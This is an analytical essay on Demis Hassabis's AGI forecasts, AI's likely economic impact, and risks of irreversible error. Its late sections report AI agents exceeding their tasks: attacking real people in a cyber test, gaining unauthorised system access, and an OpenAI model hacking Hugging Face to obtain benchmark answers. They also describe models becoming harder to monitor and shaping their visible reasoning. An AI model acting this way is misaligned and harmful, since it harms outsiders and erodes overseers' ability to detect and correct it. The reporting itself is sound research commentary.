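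The same account limits what the proofs can show about AGI. Hassabis thought the hardest part of science was "coming up with the question in the first place", and people had posed all three of these problems long before. But solving a problem can involve posing others, because a long proof usually depends on intermediate claims that someone has to think of before proving them. A system that settles the Riemann hypothesis must have helped to find some good ones. The proofs are therefore partial evidence of originality, though in pursuit of a goal that a mathematician chose in the nineteenth century.

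### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The clearest sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI. In November 2026 it published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, which evaluates AI systems, analysed the record the same month in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Researchers would normally expect the decline to slow, since under the usual scaling laws each further reduction takes a larger increase in computing power.

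This does not mean that the models became capable seven times faster, because nobody has a fixed rate for converting loss into abilities, and the figures cover only one company and one kind of text. Hassabis told Axios in December 2025 that reaching AGI would at least require scaling up present methods further. METR's result still suggests that this part of the path to AGI is getting shorter.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), however, reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The laboratory's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but the laboratory attributed that to more computing power and organisational investment. But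 in an interview reported by The News International in late November, Hassabis's successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

Both statements could be true. Suppose that writing code takes 30% of the time needed to produce a model, and that AI makes coding ten times faster. The whole job then takes 73% as long as before, so progress is only about 1.4 times faster. Even instant coding would barely improve on that, because the other 70% of the work would take just as long. Amodei had made the same point at Davos, where he listed chip manufacturing and model training time among the things AI could not easily speed up. And if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its pace. Kavukcuoglu could then fairly call that help a major factor even if the index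 kept rising in a straight line.

The October finding deserves more weight than the interview because it rests on measurements, and the company had little commercial reason to play down its own progress. It also makes the timing of Hassabis's revision curious, since he shortened his AGI forecast in the same month that his own laboratory reported no acceleration. He may have been thinking of the wider field, where OpenAI's curve was bending upward and the proofs were appearing.

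### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to Hassabis's idea of generality. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 as a set of small video games without instructions. An agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover by experiment what the objects are, what its actions do and what counts as winning (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The scoring compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number people need on their first attempt, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

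| Date | Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two columns differ in how much a model can remember. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. A provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for these features in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had struggled with the puzzles despite its success in mathematics. People keep their train of thought between moves, so the adapter is a reasonable way to test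 what a complete system can do. The standard setup is better for comparing different companies' models.

Engineers had already shown in the summer that they could make up for much of what a model lacked. NVIDIA (2026) took Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% by building an agent system around it. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. This method reached 99% on the public games. By September, models seemed to need less of this help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

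This is the best evidence that AI can do well on kinds of problems it didn't see in training. It has less bearing on two other abilities Hassabis wants. The first is deciding what is worth investigating, which is much harder than working out a goal that a designer has hidden in these games, which are tiny worlds with exact rules. The second is continual learning, in which a system keeps improving from experience after its training has ended. Remembering a game is different from this, and neither setup alters the model's parameters. At Davos, Hassabis said AGI might still need continual learning and world models, which let a system predict how its surroundings will behave.

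He expected at least some of these gaps to need new inventions. In December 2025 he guessed that "one or two more big breakthroughs" would be needed, on the scale of AlphaGo (2016) or the Transformer (2017), the neural-network design behind today's language models. Nobody can predict a discovery of that size to within a year, so his narrow ranges only make sense if he thinks the breakthroughs are close or that scaling may be enough without them. It is unclear from reports of the October interview which he believes.

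### What to watch for by 2028

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2028, that would be little evidence against his forecast. The range he gave at Stanford starts in 2029, and the one he gave in October starts late in 2028. His January estimate of even odds within five years implies only about a one-in-three chance of AGI by the end of 2028, assuming a constant chance of roughly 13% each year.

Progress on the missing abilities would be more informative. The best sign for Hassabis would be an AI system producing a scientific question or theory that specialists thought worth pursuing and experiments then supported. A result in chemistry or biology, where checking is slow, would help his case even more. An agent that got better at a job over several months, without its developers retraining it, would fill another gap. Robots that could handle unfamiliar homes and workplaces would matter too,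 since he includes physical skill in AGI.

The ARC Prize Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what its organisers call the "invention gap", according to Faisal. A high score would be encouraging but not decisive. The best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 81% in less than nine months, and a test on which scores rise so quickly may have measured something narrower than its designers hoped. Google DeepMind's own figures may be harder to dismiss. If the share of code changes that need a person drops well below 88% and the capability index begins to curve upward, self-improvement will have started to affect when AGI arrives.

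The evidence would weigh against his forecast if, at the end of 2028, AI's greatest successes were still answers to questions that people had posed and computers could check. That would leave ten months to find what was missing and build it into a working system before his October range ended, or three years before the Stanford window did.

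## Could AI bring ten times the change of the Industrial Revolution in a tenth of the time?

Hassabis's comparison is easier to defend for speed than for size. He may have meant that average output per person could double in ten years, about as much as it grew over a century of British industrialisation. Two economists known for stressing the limits on AI-driven growth have published a scenario in which that happens. If he meant ten times that gain, machines would probably have to take over nearly all work, including physical work, within about a decade. In 2026 American businesses were adopting AI quickly, but most companies surveyed reported no effect on their profits.

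In McDowell's transcript, Hassabis says AI will have "10 times the impact the Industrial Revolution was, 10 times faster", over a decade instead of a century. He calls that "a hundred X of the Industrial Revolution" and "probably an underestimate". The Stanford Daily reported only the speed and applied it to the technology itself, but Hassabis was talking about the effect on society, which could lag far behind the technology. Most of the economic dispute is about how long that lag will be.

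### Where the numbers came from

Hassabis first compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and added the numbers later. In mid-2024 he told Tony Blair that human-level AI would be "at least as big as the Industrial Revolution, possibly bigger", according to The Press and Journal. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* shows that by July 2025 he was using the full formula, ten times the change in a tenth of the time, for a hundredfold total. That summer he gave The Guardian a slightly softer version, "10 times bigger" and "maybe 10 times faster", which Crouse (2025) quoted in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*.

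Hassabis then repeated the comparison for most of a year. He used it with Bloomberg at Davos in January 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), and at the Delhi summit in February, according to Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In July, he wrote "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". Both figures stayed the same through a year in which AI went from struggling with simple puzzle games to proving famous conjectures, though an estimate based on data would probably have changed. He told Levin that he "sometimes" quantifies the change this way, which suggests that the figures are a memorable way of saying "very big and very fast".

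It is also unclear when the decade starts. On the 20VC podcast that spring, Hassabis applied the formula to AGI itself, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. He also said that AI was "a bit overhyped" for the coming year and underappreciated over about ten years. If the decade starts when AGI arrives, around 2030 by his Stanford forecast, ordinary growth in 2026 is not evidence against his claim. If it has already started, signs of the change should appear before long.

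### The arithmetic

A convenient round baseline for the Industrial Revolution is a doubling of output per head over a century, which takes growth of only 0.7% a year. Against that baseline, Hassabis's formula could mean at least three things.

| Reading | Output per head after ten years | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline, a doubling in a century | 1.07 times | 0.7% |
| The same doubling in a decade | 2 times | 7.2% |
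| Ten times the gain in a decade | 11 times | 27% |
| Ten doublings in a decade | 1,024 times | 100% |

The elevenfold figure comes from multiplying the gain by ten. A doubling adds 100% to output, so ten times that gain adds 1,000%, which makes output eleven times what it was at the start. American output per person is around $90,000 a year, and eleven times that is about $1 million. Ten doublings would take it past $90 million, which Hassabis is very unlikely to have meant.

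The "hundred X" describes the rate of change, not the total. On the elevenfold reading, people would gain ten times as much as they did in the Industrial Revolution in a tenth of the time, so the average gain per year would be a hundred times larger. Because growth compounds, the yearly growth rate would be only about 39 times that of the Industrial Revolution.

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, used "ten times faster" in another sense, to compare future growth with present growth. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, so ten times faster would be about 30% a year, which would double output every two to three years. That rate is close to the 27% in the table, and many economists now call growth of about 30% "explosive".

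Output is only one possible measure of impact. "Impact" has no agreed unit, so a claim that covers health, wealth and meaning can't be reduced to a single multiplier. Some of the greatest changes since 1800 can't happen ten times over. Around a third of British children born in 1800 died before the age of five, and now fewer than one in a hundred do, which leaves little for any technology to improve. GDP also misses things that people value. When DeepMind gave away AlphaFold's predicted structures, the statistics recorded no sale, however many months of laboratory work each one saved. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that longer healthy lives could matter more than anything AI does for growth, and Hassabis might well agree.

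### What happened in Britain

The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised estimates of British growth sharply downward in the 1980s and 1990s. By their figures, output per head hardly grew between 1760 and 1780. It then grew by about a third of 1% a year until 1801 and about half of 1% a year until 1831. Growth reached about 1% a year in the following decades.

These rates add up to a rise of about 70% in output per person between 1760 and 1860, somewhat less than the round figure of a doubling. Repeating that rise in a decade would require growth of 5.4% a year, and ten times the gain in a decade would require 23%. But Britain's population also roughly tripled in that century, so total output rose about fivefold. For total output, the required growth rates are 17.5% and 45%. It isn't obvious which measure is right for AI, because a company that runs a million more AI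 agents is adding something like population.

Growth was slow partly because inventions took so long to affect output. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Crafts estimated that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830 and had its largest effect, about 0.4 percentage points a year, between 1850 and 1870. Early engines burned a lot of coal, and water wheels were cheap. Engineers had to make the engines more efficient, and investors had to pay for the railways and mills that used them. Weaving also took decades to mechanize. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, yet Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 100,000 twenty years later.

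Electricity repeated the pattern in the United States. The economist Paul David found that many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the belts and shafts that drove the machines. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the computer. Perhaps the economy needed those inventions just to keep growing at that rate.

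Workers waited even longer than factory owners did. The historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose 37% between 1800 and 1840, while real wages stagnated and the profit rate doubled. He called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Wages then began to keep up with output. Gregory Clark's wage figures show workers gaining earlier, so historians still argue about how long the pause lasted and whether there was much of one.

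A tenfold speed-up might shorten a 40-year pause to four years, but much of Britain's adjustment happened between generations. Handloom weavers often stayed at their looms as their pay collapsed, while their children went into other trades. Over a decade the workforce consists mostly of the same people, so adults would have to do the adjusting themselves. Even a change no bigger than the first Industrial Revolution would therefore be much harder to live through in ten years than in a hundred, so Hassabis's emphasis on speed is reasonable even if he has exaggerated the size of the change.

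### The economists Hassabis complained about

At Stanford, Hassabis said he was "always a little bit astounded" by economists, who were sceptical and wanted to know where AI was showing up in GDP. He answered them with the claim they doubted, "look, it's 10 times the Industrial Revolution".

Some economists were already closer to Hassabis's view than this suggests, and seven weeks later many of them said so publicly. On 13 July, a group that included sixteen Nobel laureates released Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which says that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Executives at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed it, according to Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say we must act now on AI's economic impact* (2026). The signatories took Hassabis's scenario seriously but did not adopt it as a forecast.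 Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, told Lichtenberg (2026) that "we are driving in the fog", and the statement says only that AI "may" become radically more powerful and "could" have these effects.

Economists are still far from agreement. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, expects AI to add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years, while other researchers think growth above 30% a year is plausible. At 30% a year, an economy would be almost fourteen times its starting size after a decade.

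### The case for explosive growth

One argument for very fast growth is that AI could speed up research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times faster than the human amount. AI's growth barely affects the total while AI does only a small part of the world's thinking. Once its share rivals the human share, total research effort starts to grow at roughly AI's rate. The paper concludes that this could produce a century's worth of technical progress in less than ten years. This is very close to Hassabis's "decade instead of a century", though it is more about technology than about what people can buy.

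Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, connect research to the rest of the economy. In an ordinary economy, people can save more and buy more machines, but each extra machine adds less because there are only so many people to work with it. Growth settles down to a steady rate. The calculation changes if a computer chip can do a person's job:

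1. People spend part of the economy's output on more chips.
2. The chips run AI workers, which produce more output.
3. Some of those AI workers do research that improves the chips and the software, so the next dollar buys more AI workers than the last one did.

The outcome depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, as with I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Growth explodes if each dollar spent on running AI eventually produces more than a dollar of output.

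"Explodes" here means that output in the model reaches infinity at a fixed date, which economists call a singularity. Suppose the economy takes ten years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, so infinitely many fit within 20 years. No real economy could reach infinite output, so the result means that growth would keep speeding up until something outside the model stopped it.

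In a column on the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues calculate that AI would need to automate only 13% of tasks to set off explosive growth, if it did so equally in every sector. Automating 8% would double steady growth. Tasks in computer hardware research count for about ten times as much as tasks in producing ordinary goods, because hardware research has run into diminishing returns more slowly. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, and the singularity arrives within six years.

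Those numbers depend on an assumption that Davidson and colleagues state openly. In their basic model, extra output from the tasks AI does can always make up for a shortage of the tasks it can't do. They accept that the real economy has bottlenecks, and the six-year simulation leaves them out. They also note that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to explode. Their reply to the bottleneck problem is that growth can still take off if AI keeps moving into new tasks fast enough. This makes the speed of automation more important than the 13%. (Korinek, one of the four, now works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research at the University of Virginia.)

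In a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek found that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically in almost every model, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research speeds up this growth but may not be enough to start it, so robots may matter as much as software.

### The slowest tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, reach much lower numbers by starting from the opposite assumption. They treat tasks as links in a chain. Even with unlimited free blueprints, builders can only put up so many houses. Jones and Tonetti measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task can make output unlimited, but if σ is below 1, the scarce tasks limit output.

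They begin with an extreme case, in which AI does some tasks infinitely well and everything else stays as it was. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so with σ at one half, infinite free software would make the country only about 2% richer. All cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer, makes up about a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, doing all of that work infinitely well would raise GDP by about 19% (their March draft gives 18%). The formula can also be rearranged to calculate how much work AI would have to take over to produce the elevenfold rise.

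| Value of σ | Rise in GDP if AI does a third of the economy's work | Share AI must do for an elevenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 91% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 55% |
| 1 | No limit | Any share |

Most of the disagreement between the two camps comes from this number. Davidson and colleagues use 1 in their basic model (the bottom row), while Jones and Tonetti use the value in the top row. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes weak links.

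The top row is probably too pessimistic even if σ is 0.3. The formula holds the amount of every other task fixed, which assumes that the office workers AI replaces do no other work. If they were half the workforce, and all of them moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same production function would give a rise of about 48%. Retraining an accountant as an electrician is harder than that, so the true figure for a third of the economy is presumably between 19% and 48%, well short of a doubling.

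There is good evidence that bottlenecks matter. Jones often points out that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. Hassabis has reasoned similarly about current AI. "It's no good for it to be good at 95% of that task," he told Bloomberg, according to Stellar Moments, because people can't hand a job over until the system can do all of it. Jones and Tonetti apply this reasoning to the whole economy.

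Their full model lets AI automate research as well, so growth does speed up. In the first of two versions, machines keep improving relative to workers at the rate they have since 1950, about 3.6 percentage points a year. Growth then rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, at 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% by 2040. Income per person roughly doubles during the 2030s, about the change Britain went through in a century, so this version fits Hassabis's timescale but with a tenth of the change he describes.

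The fast version is not Jones and Tonetti's forecast. Its growth starts at 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate, so the real economy fell behind it at the outset. The slow version is also uncertain, and they label the draft preliminary. They used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks businesses had automated in each period, and call the result a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what the chatbot reported, the 3.6-point advantage of machines over workers could be as little as 0.1 points. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written in July after a talk by Jones, gives growth of 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario. It argues for at least 30%, mainly because AI could automate work sooner than Jones allows.

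Bottlenecks are a serious problem for forecasts that chatbots will bring explosive growth, because chatbots can't do most physical work. But Hassabis counts robotics as part of AGI, so in principle his AGI could do nearly every task, which makes the objection weaker against his forecast. Jones and Tonetti base their estimates on a history that contains no such machine. The remaining questions are whether people could build enough robots, mines and power stations in ten years, and whether they would want machines in every job.

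Hassabis doesn't seem to want machines to do everything, if The Stanford Daily was right that he would keep empathy and mentorship human. In Jones and Tonetti's model, even a small set of tasks that only people ever do limits growth in the long run. Output can still rise a great deal while machines take over the other tasks, especially if workers move into the jobs that remain. After that, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at those jobs, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year. The model therefore allows a decade of very fast growth, but not explosive growth that never ends.

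Economists may have to wait a long time before they can settle the question with GDP data. In the slower version of the model, Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which people always do some of them. Growth looks the same in both for the next 75 years. So Hassabis had a point when he objected to the GDP question, but he needed a better answer.

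### Adoption, profits and institutions in 2026

A quarter of American businesses were using AI by late 2026, according to a Census Bureau survey reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In computing and publishing, the share was more than 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it every day.

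This is fast by historical standards. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, and electric motors didn't supply a quarter of the mechanical power in American factories until about 1909. AI reached a quarter of businesses about four years after the release of ChatGPT, roughly seven times as quickly, which is surprisingly close to Hassabis's ten. But this overstates how quickly AI has spread by comparison, because the electricity figure measures how much work the motors did, while a business can count as an AI user if a few employees ask a chatbot for help. Gallup's 16% is a better measure of how far AI has spread into ordinary work.

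AI has been slower to affect profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies said AI had affected their operating profit at all, the same share as before. That share includes companies with tiny effects, so the share with large ones must be smaller. A company may also fail to profit from a useful technology because its competitors have it too and customers get the benefit in lower prices. But those gains would eventually raise measured productivity.

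Output per hour in the United States has grown by an average of about 2% a year since 1947, according to official figures. In the decade after 1995, the best recent stretch, it grew by about 3% a year. That boom came long after businesses started buying computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Doubling output in ten years would take more than twice the boom's annual growth rate, sustained for just as long, and the elevenfold version of Hassabis's formula would take nine times the boom's rate.

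Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain such delays with what they call the productivity J-curve, which *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises. When a business adopts a major technology, its staff spend months redesigning jobs, cleaning up data and learning new methods. The statistics include the hours this takes but mostly miss the value of what the staff have built. Measured productivity therefore understates actual productivity at first and overstates it later, when the business makes use of that earlier work. David's factory owners went through something similar when they rebuilt around electric motors.

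The J-curve is plausible, but people could use it to explain away almost any disappointing number. If it is right, the earliest adopters should pull ahead after a few years, since they started down the curve first. McKinsey's flat 37% is slight evidence against that, but it doesn't rule out the J-curve, because many early users started with chatbots and would have had to redesign their work again when agents became useful.

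Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that people should expect delays of this sort. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on the technology's abilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones, which make up much of the work of managers, doctors and officials.

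In the terms of Jones and Tonetti's model, Kapoor and his co-authors think institutions are the weakest link. No invention removes that limit directly. A hospital that gets a better diagnostic system still has to decide who is responsible for its mistakes, and a faster computer doesn't speed up that decision. But the pace isn't fixed like the supply of land, because people can choose to reform institutions, as the three authors want them to. Hassabis also told Levin that the outcome depended on what people did over the next few years. If he means that, he can't be very confident in his prediction of ten times the change in a tenth of the time.

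The best reply to Kapoor and his co-authors is that old organisations may not have to change, because new ones can replace them. A law firm with 500 staff may take ten years to reorganise around AI agents, but three lawyers who start a firm with agents from the first day could take its clients in two years. Hassabis suggested something similar, that AI might lead to more small ventures and fewer large companies. This replacement could happen quickly in software, design or accounting, where a newcomer needs little capital and customers can leave when they like. It would be slower in health care, schools and electricity, which make up a large part of the economy, because a newcomer there needs licences, buildings and often a government contract before it can serve anyone.

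## Why might there be little margin for error?

People may have little margin for error with AI because it is improving faster than they are learning to check it, and because a few of the possible mistakes would be permanent. There is good evidence that oversight is falling behind. The claim that some mistakes would be permanent rests mostly on argument rather than evidence, since AI has not yet caused a permanent one, and most of the disagreement is about this claim.

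The phrase comes from The Stanford Daily's report, which gave no reasoning for it beyond comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change. But Hassabis said enough on the record to supply an argument. In McDowell's transcript, he says that "the pace of the progress is running ahead of the understanding of it", that "the genie's not going back in the bottle", that the public can use roughly what the frontier labs have after "a delay of just a few months", and that society doesn't have long to prepare. These remarks suggest four premises:

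1. AI's abilities are outrunning people's understanding of them.
2. Some errors with AI would be permanent.
3. Dangerous abilities spread from the leading labs to everyone else within months.
4. The time left to prepare is short.

The argument depends most on the premise that some mistakes would be permanent. If people could repair every mistake, the next few years might be rough, but they would learn from whatever went wrong. Hassabis came closer to stating the other premises than this one. In his remark about the genie, he was advising students not to wish AI away, which is a milder point.

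### Watching what people don't fully understand

Doctors have used general anaesthetics since 1846 and still argue about how they work, yet anaesthesia is now very safe. Anaesthetists manage without a complete theory because they can watch a patient's breathing and pulse and change the dose within seconds. A fair objection to Hassabis, then, is that people may not need to understand AI if they can watch it closely enough.

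AI is getting harder to monitor. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Some of the most useful evidence is the reasoning that models write out as they work, which a person or another AI can read.

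In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Recent models are also better than earlier ones at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. In simulated tests, monitors that saw only a model's actions missed more. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than the institute had expected in May.

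In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as low. It had previously rated the risk "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In an outside review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent it. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

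The reason for a low risk rating matters more than the rating itself. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, it becomes less safe each time it improves, unless its safeguards improve too. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

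None of this shows that models are behaving worse. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Mills (2026) suggested in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. That is possible but difficult to confirm with weaker monitoring. If a developer catches fewer bad actions this year than last, the model may be behaving better or the monitor may be missing more. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters he expected models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor.

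### Errors that people could and couldn't repair

The mistakes of 2026 were repairable. In August, AISI reported that AI agents had gone beyond their task during one of its cybersecurity tests and taken sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By the start of October it had resumed most of the work, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

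But a mistake can be repaired only if somebody notices it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation, but someone had connected the tests to the real internet by mistake. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It didn't find the fourth, which happened in January, until August, while gathering material for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

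An error would be permanent only if it could spread beyond the reach of that sort of clean-up. A pathogen can, because it copies itself. A model's parameters can too once they are released, since the developer cannot delete other people's copies. An AI system that resisted shutdown and spread to computers its makers didn't control might be a third case, though that is much more speculative. Anthropic assessed irreversible threats separately from reversible ones, which is sensible because a monitor that raises the alarm a day late can still be very useful against reversible threats.

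Sceptics can reply that societies recover from almost anything. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and Europe recovered. By that standard, few disasters short of extinction or permanent dictatorship are irreversible, and Hassabis's argument wouldn't apply to most cyberattacks or new diseases. The reply is correct about civilisation, but it doesn't account for the people who die. Hassabis hasn't said whether he judges recovery by civilisation as a whole or also by the lives lost.

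### Hacking

At Stanford, Hassabis called AI a "dual purpose technology", more commonly known as dual-use, which means people can use the same ability to help or to harm. According to The Stanford Daily, he said frontier models could help cure diseases or develop fusion energy, but people could also use them to design pathogens or launch cyberattacks.

The danger is easiest to see in cybersecurity. Besides the incidents at Anthropic and AISI, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, to get the answers to a benchmark test, as Mills recounted. These incidents show that AI agents can get into real systems, although the models were not carrying out a criminal's plan and Anthropic's were running without the cyber safeguards it puts on released models. Mills also reported a warning from OpenAI, Anthropic and over a hundred other firms that little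 time remains to protect critical infrastructure from attackers who use AI.

Defenders have the same tools. A model that can find a flaw for a thief can also find it for the software's owner, and one repair can protect every customer, but getting people to install it is difficult. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used the flaw to lock hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals. AI will probably make finding and fixing flaws much faster, but a hospital may still wait weeks to restart a machine that its staff are using.

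### A biology trial with 153 novices

Biological weapons could do more lasting harm, but making one requires work with living material, and AI's help with that work is harder to measure. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of such help, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off.

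Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant. Both groups thought YouTube was the most helpful resource. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

The main result rested on nine successes in total, too few to reveal a moderate benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate ran from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though anything from 0.74 to 2.62 times was plausible. So the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists,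 but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. It also didn't test trained biologists, who start with skills the novices lacked.

The result is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, whereas many people had assumed that the barrier was tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that comes only from doing it. Better chatbots would not help much with tacit knowledge, but models from 2026 are more accurate, so one of the obstacles has shrunk. Whether novices would now succeed is unknown until someone repeats the trial.

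Results from computer-based tests are more alarming. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. But laboratory work is a bottleneck even for professionals. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it with physical experiments. Estimates of biological risk based only on written tests are therefore probably too high.

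Hassabis has also warned about nuclear threats. The physical barrier to these is much higher, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply.

### The "bad actor problem"

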